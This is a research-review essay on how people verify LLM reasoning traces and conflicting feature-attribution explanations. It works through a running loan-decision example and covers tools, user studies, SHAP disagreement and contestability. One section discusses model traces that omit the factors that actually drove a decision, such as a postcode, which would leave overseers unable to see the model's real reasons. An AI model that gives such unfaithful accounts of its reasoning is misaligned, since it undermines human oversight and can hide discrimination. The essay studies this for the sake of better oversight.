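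A justification of a wrong answer sometimes contains visible flaws. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPHIONALE*, had the model GPT-5.4 justify the right answer to 120 puzzles and a wrong answer to 60 others. Two people checked the reasoning and found that 43% of the justifications of wrong answers contained false or invented evidence, 50% drew a conclusion that didn't follow, and 17% left out a crucial constraint. The justifications of right answers had almost none of these flaws. But a reader can check the steps of a puzzle. A loan officer can't do the same with the claim that two late payments may reflect one bad month, because it is neither false nor illogical.

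### Finding errors in the reasoning

Few people will read a whole reasoning trace, since even a small reasoning model can write over 15,000 words and word fragments on a maths question. Several research groups have therefore built interfaces that break the reasoning into steps, and some have tested whether these help people find more mistakes.

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting solutions to school maths problems. One was plain text. The other three were interactive and showed the solution as a chain of short steps, lines of simplified program code, or a graph with arrows linking each quantity to the next. Each of 125 students judged ten solutions in one format. If they thought a solution was wrong, they had to say which step contained the error.

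| | Plain text | Chain | Program | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged correctly | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Wrong step identified | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Average seconds per solution | 64.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 57.9 |

Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who marked everything as incorrect would have scored 90% on the first measure, higher than any group's score. The second measure is more convincing because the solutions had four to seven steps and a guess would usually be wrong. On that measure, scores were 19 percentage points higher with the graph than with plain text. The differences in time were not significant. The paper also reports the same test statistic for all three measures, which is probably a mistake, so the exact strength of the results is uncertain.

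It is also unclear whether interaction produced the gain. All three interactive formats put the problem beside the solution, summarised the key numbers and gave each quantity its own colour. The plain text did none of this, so the comparison again lacks informational parity, and a static page with the same features might have worked equally well.

Graphionale came closer to a fair comparison. It draws reasoning as an argument map, in which premises support or count against intermediate conclusions, and users can open and close the branches. The researchers produced a text version from the same map, with headings and bullet points, so both versions had the same content. They randomly assigned people to graphs or text, and to verbal logic puzzles or visual puzzles about completing a pattern of shapes. The results cover the 204 people who passed the attention checks. Participants answered, read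 the reasoning and then answered again. The reasoning supported a wrong answer in five of the 15 puzzles.

| Graph compared with text | Logic puzzles in words | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong reasoning (overreliance) | 14 points less | no significant difference |
| Rejected right reasoning (underreliance) | no significant difference | 19 points more |
| Gave the right answer despite wrong reasoning | 13 points more | 23 points less |
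| Satisfaction rating | 0.76 lower | 0.74 higher |

On the word puzzles, the graph helped on the hard ones, where it cut overreliance by 20 points. Each box held one inference, so readers could check the logic step by step. On the visual puzzles, the graph described shapes in words, and readers had to translate each box back into the picture. They spent less time on the graphs than on the text (28 seconds versus 37) but found the graphs more demanding.

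People liked the graphs better for the puzzles where graphs made their decisions worse, and liked them less where graphs helped. The experiment on fatty food found a similar mismatch between preference and performance. If users could choose between graph and text, many would probably pick the format that helps them less. Graphs reduced overreliance more in people who enjoy thinking hard, but these people also rejected more correct reasoning, so some of the effect on them was general scepticism.

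A third tool, ReTrace, makes traces easier to read, but there is no sign yet that it helps people catch errors. In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) used one language model to sort another's trace into phases, such as a first solution and later rechecking. Users see a one-sentence summary of each phase and can click through to the original text. Eighteen people tried two such layouts and the raw trace on a maths question, a reading question and a logic puzzle.

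The layouts significantly improved understanding on only one measure, estimating what share of the trace was rechecking. People's estimates were typically off by 0.3 percentage points with the layouts and 14.6 with the raw trace, but the layouts displayed that share. Nearly everyone judged the final answer correctly (17 of 18 people with the raw trace, 17 and 16 with the layouts), so there was almost no room for improvement. People found the layouts easier to use, and all but one preferred them.

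### Having a say in the reasoning

Other tools let people change the reasoning, and their developers have mostly measured how users feel about doing so. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a tool that displays a trace as a growing tree of topics. Users can add, edit, delete or regenerate any part. Hippo also pauses and prompts users for input where their own knowledge might matter. The model then writes its answer from the edited reasoning. For example, a loan officer could add to the branch about late payments that the applicant was in hospital at the time, and get an answer that takes this into account.

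Sixteen people worked through two personal dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of parents whose memory is failing, using Hippo for one and a plain version for the other. The plain version showed the trace as ordinary text, which people could also edit.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Editable text | Hippo |
|---|---|---|
| I could easily control the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 |
| I could make sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 |
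| I was aware of the assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 |
| I feel confident about my decision | 5.06 | 6.06 |
| I am satisfied with the response | 5.50 | 6.06 (not significant) |

Both versions allowed editing, so the rise in perceived control must have come from something else, probably the tree and the pauses. One participant said of the plain-text version, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." Only four people typed their own experiences or opinions into that version. Even with Hippo, people rarely changed anything unless the tool prompted them to, but all of them responded when it did. This suggests that a system should guide users to the point where their choice matters.

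The dilemmas had no right answer, so the experiment could not show whether people found errors, made better decisions, or had good reason for their higher confidence. Seven people said they read the final answer more cautiously after working with Hippo, and seven said less cautiously. One of the less cautious readers explained that the answer would fit their feedback, which is a poor reason to trust it if the feedback was mistaken.

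*CogInstrument* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) instead lets people edit a graph of their own reasoning. The tool picks out beliefs, preferences and constraints from a conversation about a plan, such as a trip, and draws how they depend on each other. Twelve people who tried it reported more trust and a stronger sense of agency than with an ordinary chat, though these are again ratings. This kind of graph has an advantage over a model's trace because people can compare it with what they actually think, whereas reading a trace doesn't tell them how the model reached its answer.

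### Missing steps and a confident tone

Whether a second line of reasoning helps depends partly on which flaws people notice in the first. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested which flaws people notice in reasoning about moral judgements. Each of 800 crowdworkers saw a picture, a short description of a situation, and an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, with its reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inserting an invented detail. They also varied the tone, using words like "perhaps" or "clearly".

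| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement with verdict (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Missing steps were the hardest flaw to notice, because readers had to think of something that wasn't on the screen. People who missed an error trusted the AI almost as much as those who read intact reasoning (3.12 against 3.23), while those who noticed one trusted it much less (1.99). Every participant had to say whether the reasoning contained an error, so readers who aren't asked to look for errors would probably notice fewer.

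People were less likely to report an error when the reasoning was worded confidently. They reported one 50.4% of the time with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Trust and agreement hardly changed. These rates are too low to be averages over flawed reasoning alone, so they seem to include reasoning without errors, and some of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms. Tone made the most difference when a step was missing.

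Missing steps are also common in practice. Park and colleagues collected reasoning from six models about 200 situations and found that 56% to 68% of it left something out, depending on the model. A language model made these judgments, although two people agreed with it on 92% of a sample.

A second trace could be useful here. If one run never mentions that the applicant has a stable job and another does, an officer who reads both can see the omission. An officer who read only the first trace, however carefully, would miss it unless they thought of the job themselves. None of these experiments tested whether people use a second trace in this way.

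A checklist might achieve the same with less reading. When Park and colleagues asked a model a general question about whether reasoning contained an error, it caught 31% of the missing steps. When the question listed the kinds of error to look for, the model caught 79% without raising more false alarms. The researchers did not test whether such a list also helps people.

### A contradiction as a warning

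Contradictions are easier to notice than missing steps, and they can warn people about answers they couldn't otherwise check. When two statements contradict each other, the reader can tell without any outside knowledge that at least one is false.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, one question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. ChatGPT's explanation for the wrong answer began with "yes" but later put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this, though the researchers had not planned it.

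People agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent, 69.7% when it contradicted itself, and about 73% when there was no explanation. Consistent explanations therefore made people more likely to accept wrong answers, while self-contradictory ones kept agreement close to the level with no explanation.

The effect on reliance was modest, since most people still accepted the contradictory answers. The three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways. For example, the population figures let people work out the right answer. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment did not measure how often a contradiction would lead people to reject a right answer. Each explanation was under 180 words, whereas in a trace of 15,000 words the two contradictory statements could be many pages apart.

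Contradictions can also arise between replies. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and could ask it anything. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had dated Tesla's first car to 2008 in one reply and 2006 in another, and reached the right answer after three more rounds of questions.

However, asking for more reasoning didn't usually help. In the second half of the study, people tried prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong", but they kept their previous answer on 44 of 47 questions. Their confidence rose on 19 and fell on eight. The study was too small to measure the effect on accuracy, but further replies seem to have reassured people more often than they corrected them.

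### Ten answers at once

Showing many replies together can make contradictions between them easier to find. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed each of 19 people three versions of an interface, with one answer from GPT-4, ten answers to the same question, or ten answers with similar passages in matching colours. Afterwards, participants rated their workload, their trust and how human the AI seemed. None of these ratings differed significantly between the versions.

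With 19 participants, the study could have detected only large effects. Participants had at most two minutes for one answer and four minutes for ten plain answers, so they may have skimmed, which would explain why their workload did not rise. The researchers also did not score whether participants reached the right answer.

The interviews suggest another reason for the lack of an overall effect. People drew opposite conclusions from the same kind of evidence. One participant saw conflicting answers and decided the model "has no idea what it's talking about", while another thought varied answers showed how much the model knew. A third said of answers that agreed, "I wouldn't even check Google."

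One of the questions, a riddle about three women, shows why agreement can mislead. Keira is the oldest child in her family, Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs, Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Who has an elder brother? The answer is Clarissa. Of the ten replies printed in the paper, eight begin by naming Keira and only two name Clarissa, so a majority vote would have been wrong. But five of the eight then contradict that answer by stating that Keira's brother must be younger than her. Checking the reasoning for contradictions would have been a better guide than counting the answers.

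Newer models seldom fail riddles like this, but counting answers has the same weakness on harder questions. Suppose a model judges 100 loan applications:

- On 60 of them, every run gives the right answer.
- On 15, every run gives the wrong answer, perhaps because the model misreads foreign credit records.
- On the other 25, each run is as likely to be right as wrong.

A single run is right 72.5% of the time on average. If the lender runs the model ten times per application, all ten runs will agree on about 75 of every 100 applications and be right on 60 of those, or 80%. They will almost always split on the other 25, where the majority is right only about half the time. A split is therefore a good reason for the officer to look more closely. Agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if the runs made mistakes independently. Ten matching answers would then be wrong less than once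 in 10,000 cases, but here they are wrong one time in five. More runs would not help with the 15 applications that the model always gets wrong.

Variety may be more welcome when a question has no single right answer. Four of the 19 participants asked about work-life balance, and one of them had more trust in ten suggestions because they could always find something they approved of. Choosing this way is reasonable for a hobby, but it would let loan officers pick reasons that confirm whatever they already thought.

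### Why a trace may not give the real reasons

Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), distinguishes whether an explanation is faithful to what the model did, plausible to the reader, and useful for the reader's purpose. An explanation can have one of these qualities without the others. The experiments on finding errors measured usefulness, and ratings mostly capture plausibility, but neither measures faithfulness.

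When a model writes a case for an answer that the user named, there is no reason to expect the text to describe how the model decided. A trace that the model writes before answering is more likely to do so, because the model processes its own words as it continues and they can influence the result. But the model also processes the whole application, so details missing from the trace can influence the result too.

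Suppose the application includes a postcode and the model has learnt to associate some postcodes with default. The trace might mention only debt and late payments, even if the postcode changed the decision. The lender could check by changing only the postcode and running the model 100 times on each version. If the model refuses 70 times with one postcode and 40 times with the other, and none of the traces mention postcodes, they have left out something that affected the answer, an omission the officer could not have detected from a single trace.

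Another kind of test removes or alters a step in the trace and checks whether the answer changes. If the model still refuses after the lender deletes the sentence about late payments, that sentence may have been unnecessary, but the test is not conclusive because the late payments are still in the application. Researchers have proposed several such measures, and Sun's thesis includes a framework for checking whether they are reliable. A good score on one of them therefore does not prove that a trace is faithful.

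The tools can also make what users see differ from the trace. A second language model writes ReTrace's summaries, and Felder and colleagues do not claim that the underlying trace reflects the first model's actual computation. Hippo highlights the parts of the reasoning linked to each sentence of the answer, but a second model makes these links by judging whether the two texts fit together in meaning. A highlighted step would therefore support the sentence, but it may not have led to it.

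Unfaithful reasoning traces matter more in some tasks than in others. A valid solution to a maths problem proves its answer regardless of how the model found it, so students who check each step lose little if the trace is unfaithful. In a loan decision, the displayed reasons seldom prove the answer, and the lender may need to know the model's actual reasons, for instance to rule out discrimination.

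Choosing among traces can't supply those reasons. If ten runs refuse the applicant and give different reasons, an officer might pick the one about debt and file it. That would not change what produced the refusals, and it would make the postcode's influence harder to discover. The traces are still useful as lists of points to check against the application. An interface could present them that way and show whether each came from a fresh run or from a request to argue for a particular answer.

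Editing a trace is different because the edited text does affect the next answer. But the new answer shows what the model concludes from the officer's premises, and is weak evidence of why the model first refused. An officer who deletes every worry about debt may well get an approval. The interface should therefore keep the original answer visible beside the new one.

### Telling information from persuasion

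Seeing several lines of reasoning could help people notice gaps, contradictions and uncertainty, or it could merely give them more persuasive text to read. Earlier experiments showed that reading arguments for and against an answer can lead people to rate right and wrong answers more similarly. To distinguish these effects, researchers would have to measure whether people change their minds more often when the first answer was wrong than when it was right.

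Suppose a model was right on 70 of 100 past loan applications, and an officer would normally follow it. The officer then reads a second line of reasoning for the opposite decision.

| How often the officer switches | When the model was right (70 cases) | When it was wrong (30 cases) | Change in right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text only persuades | 20% (14 lost) | 20% (6 gained) | −8 |
| The text informs | 10% (7 lost) | 30% (9 gained) | +2 |

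The officer switches in 20 cases in the first row and 16 in the second, so a study that counted only switches would miss the difference.

An experiment could run a current model 20 times on each of several hundred past applications and give different groups of officers different material:

- One answer with its reasoning.
- The same, plus a count of how often the 20 runs refused and approved.
- The same, plus the count and one line of reasoning from a run that disagreed, if there was one.
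- One answer with its reasoning, plus a case for the opposite decision that the model always writes on request.
- One answer with its reasoning, plus a second line of reasoning for the same answer.

If the count alone helped officers as much as the count with the opposing reasons, they could skip the text. The case written on request is available for every application, so its existence doesn't indicate how certain the model was. If it swayed officers as often when the model was right as when it was wrong, its effect would come from persuasion. The group given two texts for the same answer would show how much confidence comes simply from reading more.

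The applications should include many on which all 20 runs agree and are wrong, because officers may check less carefully when they see a unanimous count. In some cases, the first text should leave out an important step that the second includes. Researchers could then ask officers what the first text left out, to test whether comparing traces helps people notice missing steps, the flaw they most often miss. Researchers should also record how long officers spend on each text, to see whether they read the second one at all.

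## Whether users should choose among conflicting explanations of one prediction

When users are offered several explanations of one prediction, those explanations can contradict each other. A data scientist who runs two attribution methods on one model's refusal may find that they rank different features as most important. Dissenting explanations, by contrast, come from a second model that gives a different answer.

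### Three accounts of one score

The lender's points formula shows exactly how it reaches a decision, but attribution methods can still explain the same decision differently. Suppose the application form also records age, which the formula ignores. The table shows three ways to break down the refused applicant's score.

| | Make-up of the score | Compared with the average applicant | Compared with approved applicants |
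|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +30 | −6 | −6 |
| Debt | −20 | −10 | −1 |
| Late payments | −10 | −5 | −8 |
| Age | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Top three | income, debt, late payments | debt, income, late payments | late payments, income, age |

The first method multiplies each feature's weight by the applicant's value. For a complex model, developers replace the weight with the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with the feature, and call the method Gradient×Input. The second method, SHAP, uses the average applicant as the baseline.

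The third method also uses Shapley values, the rule from game theory behind SHAP, but differs in two ways. Its baseline is the lender's approved applicants, who in this example average an income of 38,000, a debt of 19,000 and 0.4 late payments. It also credits each feature for the information that feature carries about the others. Suppose approved applicants of this person's age earn 34,000 on average, and that no other features are related. Learning the applicant's age then lowers the expected score by 4 points. Once the income is known, the total drop is 8 points, whether or not the age is known. If age comes first, it gets −4 and income gets the remaining −4. If income comes first, it gets −8 and age gets nothing. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, −2 for age and −6 for income.

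The three columns show different things: what the score consists of, how this person differs from the average applicant, and how they differ from people who got a loan. None of the columns contains a mistake. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements to such choices, including the baseline and what it means for a feature to be absent. They also cite a proof that no attribution method can satisfy even a short list of reasonable requirements, so better software will not eliminate the disagreements.

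Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, define several measures of how closely two explanations agree. Feature agreement is the share of top features that the two explanations have in common. Rank agreement is the share that also hold the same position in both, and sign agreement is the share that also push the output in the same direction in both.

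The first method's top three features are income, debt and late payments, and the third's are late payments, income and age. Two of the three features match, so feature agreement is 67%. Neither shared feature holds the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 0%. Late payments have the same sign in both lists, but income counts in the applicant's favour in one and against them in the other.

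| Methods compared | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | Sign agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make-up of the score, approved applicants | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Make-up of the score, average applicant | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| Average applicant, approved applicants | 67% | 33% | 67% |

### Random samples and equally good models

The same method can also give different explanations of one prediction. An exact Shapley value requires the model's output for every combination of features, over a million for 20 features. Common versions of SHAP therefore test only some combinations, and fill in the missing features from a random sample of past applicants, often 100. A different sample gives a slightly different baseline.

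Suppose income and late payments are unrelated, with standard deviations of 15,000 and 1. If each run uses 100 past applicants, income's share, −6, would typically vary by 1.5 points between runs, and the late payments' share, −5, by 0.5. About one run in four would rank late payments above income.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much SHAP explanations vary by running SHAP five times on the same model and cases. In one example, a neural network predicted with high confidence that a loan should be refused. One run listed the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the loan's duration as the top three features. Another listed savings, the checking account and credit history, so the two lists had no features in common.

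That example is extreme. On the small German dataset it comes from, the feature that most often ranked first did so in about 96% of runs with this type of network. On a larger credit dataset, it did so in only 70%, and two runs named different leading features in 42.9% of comparisons. A more careful way of sampling reduced that disagreement to 32.0%. The scores hardly changed, but many features had similar scores, so small shifts reordered them. Krishna and colleagues studied disagreement between methods, and Hwang and colleagues add that even a menu offering only SHAP could give two applicants with identical details different reasons.

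A third source is model multiplicity. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models on 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictions can have substantially different attributions. Attributions mostly agreed between models of the same type but often differed between tree-based and linear models. Suppose the lender had instead chosen a formula that ignores late payments and subtracts 1.5 points for every 1,000 of debt. That formula would also give the refused applicant 30 − 30 = 0 points, but no explanation of it would mention late payments.

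Advice can fail for the same reason. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, reports that counterfactuals from one model often don't work for another that is equally good. Under the first formula, the applicant would have been approved with one late payment instead of two. But if they waited for a late payment to drop off their record and the lender had switched to the second formula by then, they would still be refused.

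### How practitioners pick one

Krishna and colleagues were the first to study how people deal with these conflicts, although they credit Neely and colleagues with showing a year earlier that methods rank features differently. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often found that the results disagreed. Nearly all thought that scores from different methods could not be compared, so they looked at the top features, their order and their signs.

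The researchers then tested six explanation methods on four datasets. The methods tended to disagree more when the data had more features or the model was more complex. On news articles, where every word is a feature, rank agreement was mostly below 10%.

In a separate online study, 25 people from universities and companies compared pairs of explanations of a model that predicts reoffending. When they saw a conflict, they could rely on either explanation or on neither. They chose SHAP in about two thirds of the conflicts that involved it, and Gradient×Input in only 7%. They gave three main kinds of reason:

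- One method was better in itself, for example because of its theory or because it was newer (33%).
- One explanation fitted their intuition better (32%).
- SHAP and LIME are the usual methods for data in tables (23%).

A method's theory can be a good reason to choose it if the theory suits the question, but its publication date and popularity are poor reasons. Fourteen participants had met conflicting explanations in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of responses showed arbitrary rules or no solution, is a rough estimate because it comes from these 14 people.

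### What goes wrong with a menu

Choosing an explanation by intuition is risky because an explanation should show what the model does, even when that is unexpected. An officer who believes that debt decides most loans will find the comparison with the average applicant convincing, while a colleague who distrusts people with late payments will prefer the comparison with approved applicants. Both can become more certain of their views, although the two explanations describe the same formula.

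With more methods, an officer can more easily find an explanation that matches their guess. Suppose any of three features could come first, and each method picks one at random. A single method would match the officer's guess one time in three. With three methods, at least one would match it 70% of the time, and with five methods, 87%. Real methods share assumptions and agree more often than that, so the true rise would be smaller. An officer can also choose the matching explanation without wanting to avoid the truth, unlike Chan's participants, who had a financial reason not to look.

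The provider has the same freedom to select and often a stronger motive, such as hiding a counterfactual that reveals the model's use of gender. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) found that such selective reporting is hard for an outside auditor to detect afterwards, even with full access to the stated procedure. Valid counterfactuals for one person vary so much that a selected one usually looks ordinary. An auditor who reproduces the reported explanation learns that the procedure could have produced it, but not whether the provider saw others and left them out.

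An applicant who receives only one explanation has even less chance of noticing what the provider has hidden. Letting applicants choose from a list of explanations would help against a provider who hides things, if the list is complete. It would not reduce applicants' tendency to pick the explanation that fits what they already believe.

### Fixing the method in advance

Hinns and colleagues want the choice made before anyone sees the results. Providers would publish their full procedure, including its random settings and computing budget, and regulators would agree on shared standards for each sector, such as banking. The officer and the lender would then both lose most of their freedom to choose among explanations.

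A fixed method can be consistently misleading. Hwang and colleagues tested a version of SHAP that replaces the random sample with a few typical cases. Its results barely changed between runs, but they often differed from a calculation that used all the training data. For one type of model, the top three features differed by more than the researchers' benchmark in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for ordinary random samples. A lender allowed to fix its own method could also choose a baseline that rarely highlights an awkward feature. The case for a fixed method is therefore much stronger when someone other than the lender chooses it.

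Randomness is easier to deal with. In the loan example, averaging 25 runs would reduce the chance of ranking late payments above income from about one in four to less than one in 1,000. On Hwang and colleagues' larger credit dataset, each run took roughly ten seconds of computing per applicant, so 25 runs would take about four minutes. That is practical for a contested refusal, though perhaps not for every application.

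Users can keep some control even if they don't choose the explanation method. An applicant could choose between "how do I differ from the average applicant?" and "how do I differ from people you approved?", with one prescribed method for each question. Most of the professionals Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed wanted this arrangement. It would also make clear that the columns of the first table answer different questions.

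### Showing how far the methods agree

Another approach is to show several explanations together and mark where they conflict. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for a type of model made of many decision trees. The tool colours a grid by how three attribution methods score each range of a feature's values, and adds squares showing how many of the model's rules use that range.

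On the German loan data, all the methods linked long loans and large amounts to bad credit risk. For other instalment plans, the three attribution methods agreed, but the rules showed the opposite effect. For age, two of the attribution methods showed effects across the whole range, while the third showed one only among the youngest applicants. A loan officer who had seen only one method's explanation could not have known that the finding about older applicants was uncertain.

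Three specialists tried the tool on weather data. All thought it would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but only one felt they understood why the model had made its prediction. The weather expert, who knew little about XAI, found it hard to relate the rules to the attributions. Because the study had three participants and did not test their decisions, it is evidence only that experts like the idea. Loan applicants would probably find such a grid even harder to understand.

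Methods can also agree about a model that is wrong, as Kathirgamanathan and colleagues stress, or agree because they share a definition. In Krishna and colleagues' tests, certain pairs of gradient methods consistently agreed and others consistently disagreed, so whether a display could report that "four out of five methods agree" would depend on which five the designer had included.

Sarpong and Commey suggest checks to run before treating a conflict as real. The methods should explain the same output in terms of the same features, and they should use the same baseline and treatment of absent features. The analyst should then measure how much of the difference comes from approximation. The methods substantively disagree only if the conflict survives these checks. The three accounts of the loan score fail the second check, so a warning about their low agreement would alarm the applicant for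 no reason. It is more informative to run one method repeatedly and report how often each ranking appears, because every run estimates the same quantity. For example, "Late payments ranked above income in 26 of 100 runs" shows the applicant that the two mattered about equally.

*GRANITE* (2026) offers a narrower version of this reply. It looks for groups of cases in which explanations agree even though they handle absent features and combinations of features differently. An interface could then show whether the applicant belongs to such a group.

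Developers can increase agreement between explanation methods by changing the model. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) penalised a neural network during training whenever two explanation methods disagreed. On housing data, this raised the share of feature pairs that two other methods ordered the same way from 56% to 79%. In one of their tests, on electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The researchers note that agreement alone does not make a model easier to interpret. The higher figure also does not show that the explanations became more faithful, and methods with different baselines can disagree even about the simple points formula.

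### Contesting the decision

If explanations conflict, an applicant might reasonably ask the lender to reconsider. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, argue that explanations alone are too weak a basis for that request. Suppose an explanation suggests that asking for a larger loan would improve the applicant's chances, which seems absurd. Even if it is absurd, this shows only that the model errs somewhere among similar cases, and the decision about this applicant may still be correct. The same holds when two methods rank different features first, because both describe the same refusal of an applicant who has 0 points and needs five.

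Freiesleben and colleagues accept three other grounds for reversing a decision. The first is a conflict between the predictions of equally good models. Suppose a lender trains ten models in the same way, with equally good results, and seven refuse the applicant while three approve. Three of the models are wrong if the applicant's details justify refusal, and seven are wrong if they justify approval. Either way, a model picked at random from the ten has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person.

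The lender must choose the models without regard to the applicant, so it cannot include one retrained to approve a particular person. If 30% of the models approve the applicant, that is a reason to doubt the refusal, but it does not show that approval is right, since the other 70% still produce a refusal. Having a person review the decision seems better than reversing it automatically.

Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, asked crowdworkers what should happen when two equally good models conflict over a decision such as whom to hire. The crowdworkers preferred to leave the decision to a human expert. They strongly disliked choosing at random, which some philosophers recommend, and using one model while ignoring the conflict, which is the usual practice.

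The other two grounds are wrong information about the applicant and relevant evidence that the model did not use. For these, a choice of explanations can help. An applicant who sees late payments at the top of one list may check the record and find that one of the two belongs to somebody else. The correct score would be 30 − 20 − 5 = 5, enough for approval. Another list might lead the applicant to check the recorded debt. Which explanation is best matters less when people use them to decide what to check. Freiesleben and colleagues also want applicants to be able to test the model on corrected details, and say that European data protection law arguably already gives people a right to such evidence. Lenders may object that training extra models is expensive and that answering "what if?" questions gives away trade secrets.

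Their argument concerns whether the decision should stand, but a lender may also owe the applicant an honest reason. Meyer and colleagues point out that US credit law requires lenders to justify refusals. If one run of SHAP attributes a refusal to savings and the next attributes it to the size of the loan, the refusal may be sound even though the stated reason depends partly on chance. The applicant could fairly object to that reason, and averaging the runs would address the objection.

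### Testing with a planted reason

Researchers rarely know the true reasons behind a complex model's output, so they can't easily tell whether a user picked the right explanation. Sarpong and Commey describe a method from research on text classifiers in which researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm that the model uses it, and see which explanation methods reveal it. The same method would work for testing whether users choose an explanation that reveals the shortcut.

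A team could train a loan model to rely on postcode. Loan officers would first write down which feature they expected to matter most, then be split into four groups. The first group would get one explanation from a method fixed beforehand, the second a menu of conflicting explanations, the third the same explanations with the conflicts marked, and the fourth a choice of questions, each answered by a fixed method. All the officers would name the main reasons for several refusals and predict the model's decisions on new applicants.

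The menu would be harmful if officers who had it mostly picked the explanation that matched their first guess and missed the postcode more often than officers given a fixed method. If officers who chose a question did as well as the fixed-method group and got more useful answers, users should choose the question but not the method. Marking conflicts would be worth the added clutter only if it led officers to look again at cases where their first guess was wrong. The study should include at least one method that misses the postcode, because it would overstate the benefit of fixing a method if every method worked.

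Past loans could show whether disagreement between models justifies a review. The lender knows the outcome only for people who got a loan, so researchers would take past borrowers whom a new model would have refused and train several equally good alternatives to that model. If the borrowers on whom the models disagree repaid much more often than those whom every model would have refused, disagreement would be a sound reason to reopen a case.

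Selective reporting by providers should be studied in a trial with auditors, because applicants see too little to judge it. Some mock lenders would report honestly and others selectively. Half of each group would follow a shared standard, and the other half would choose their own procedures. The standard would have worked if auditors could tell the honest lenders from the selective ones, or if the selective lenders had little left to select.
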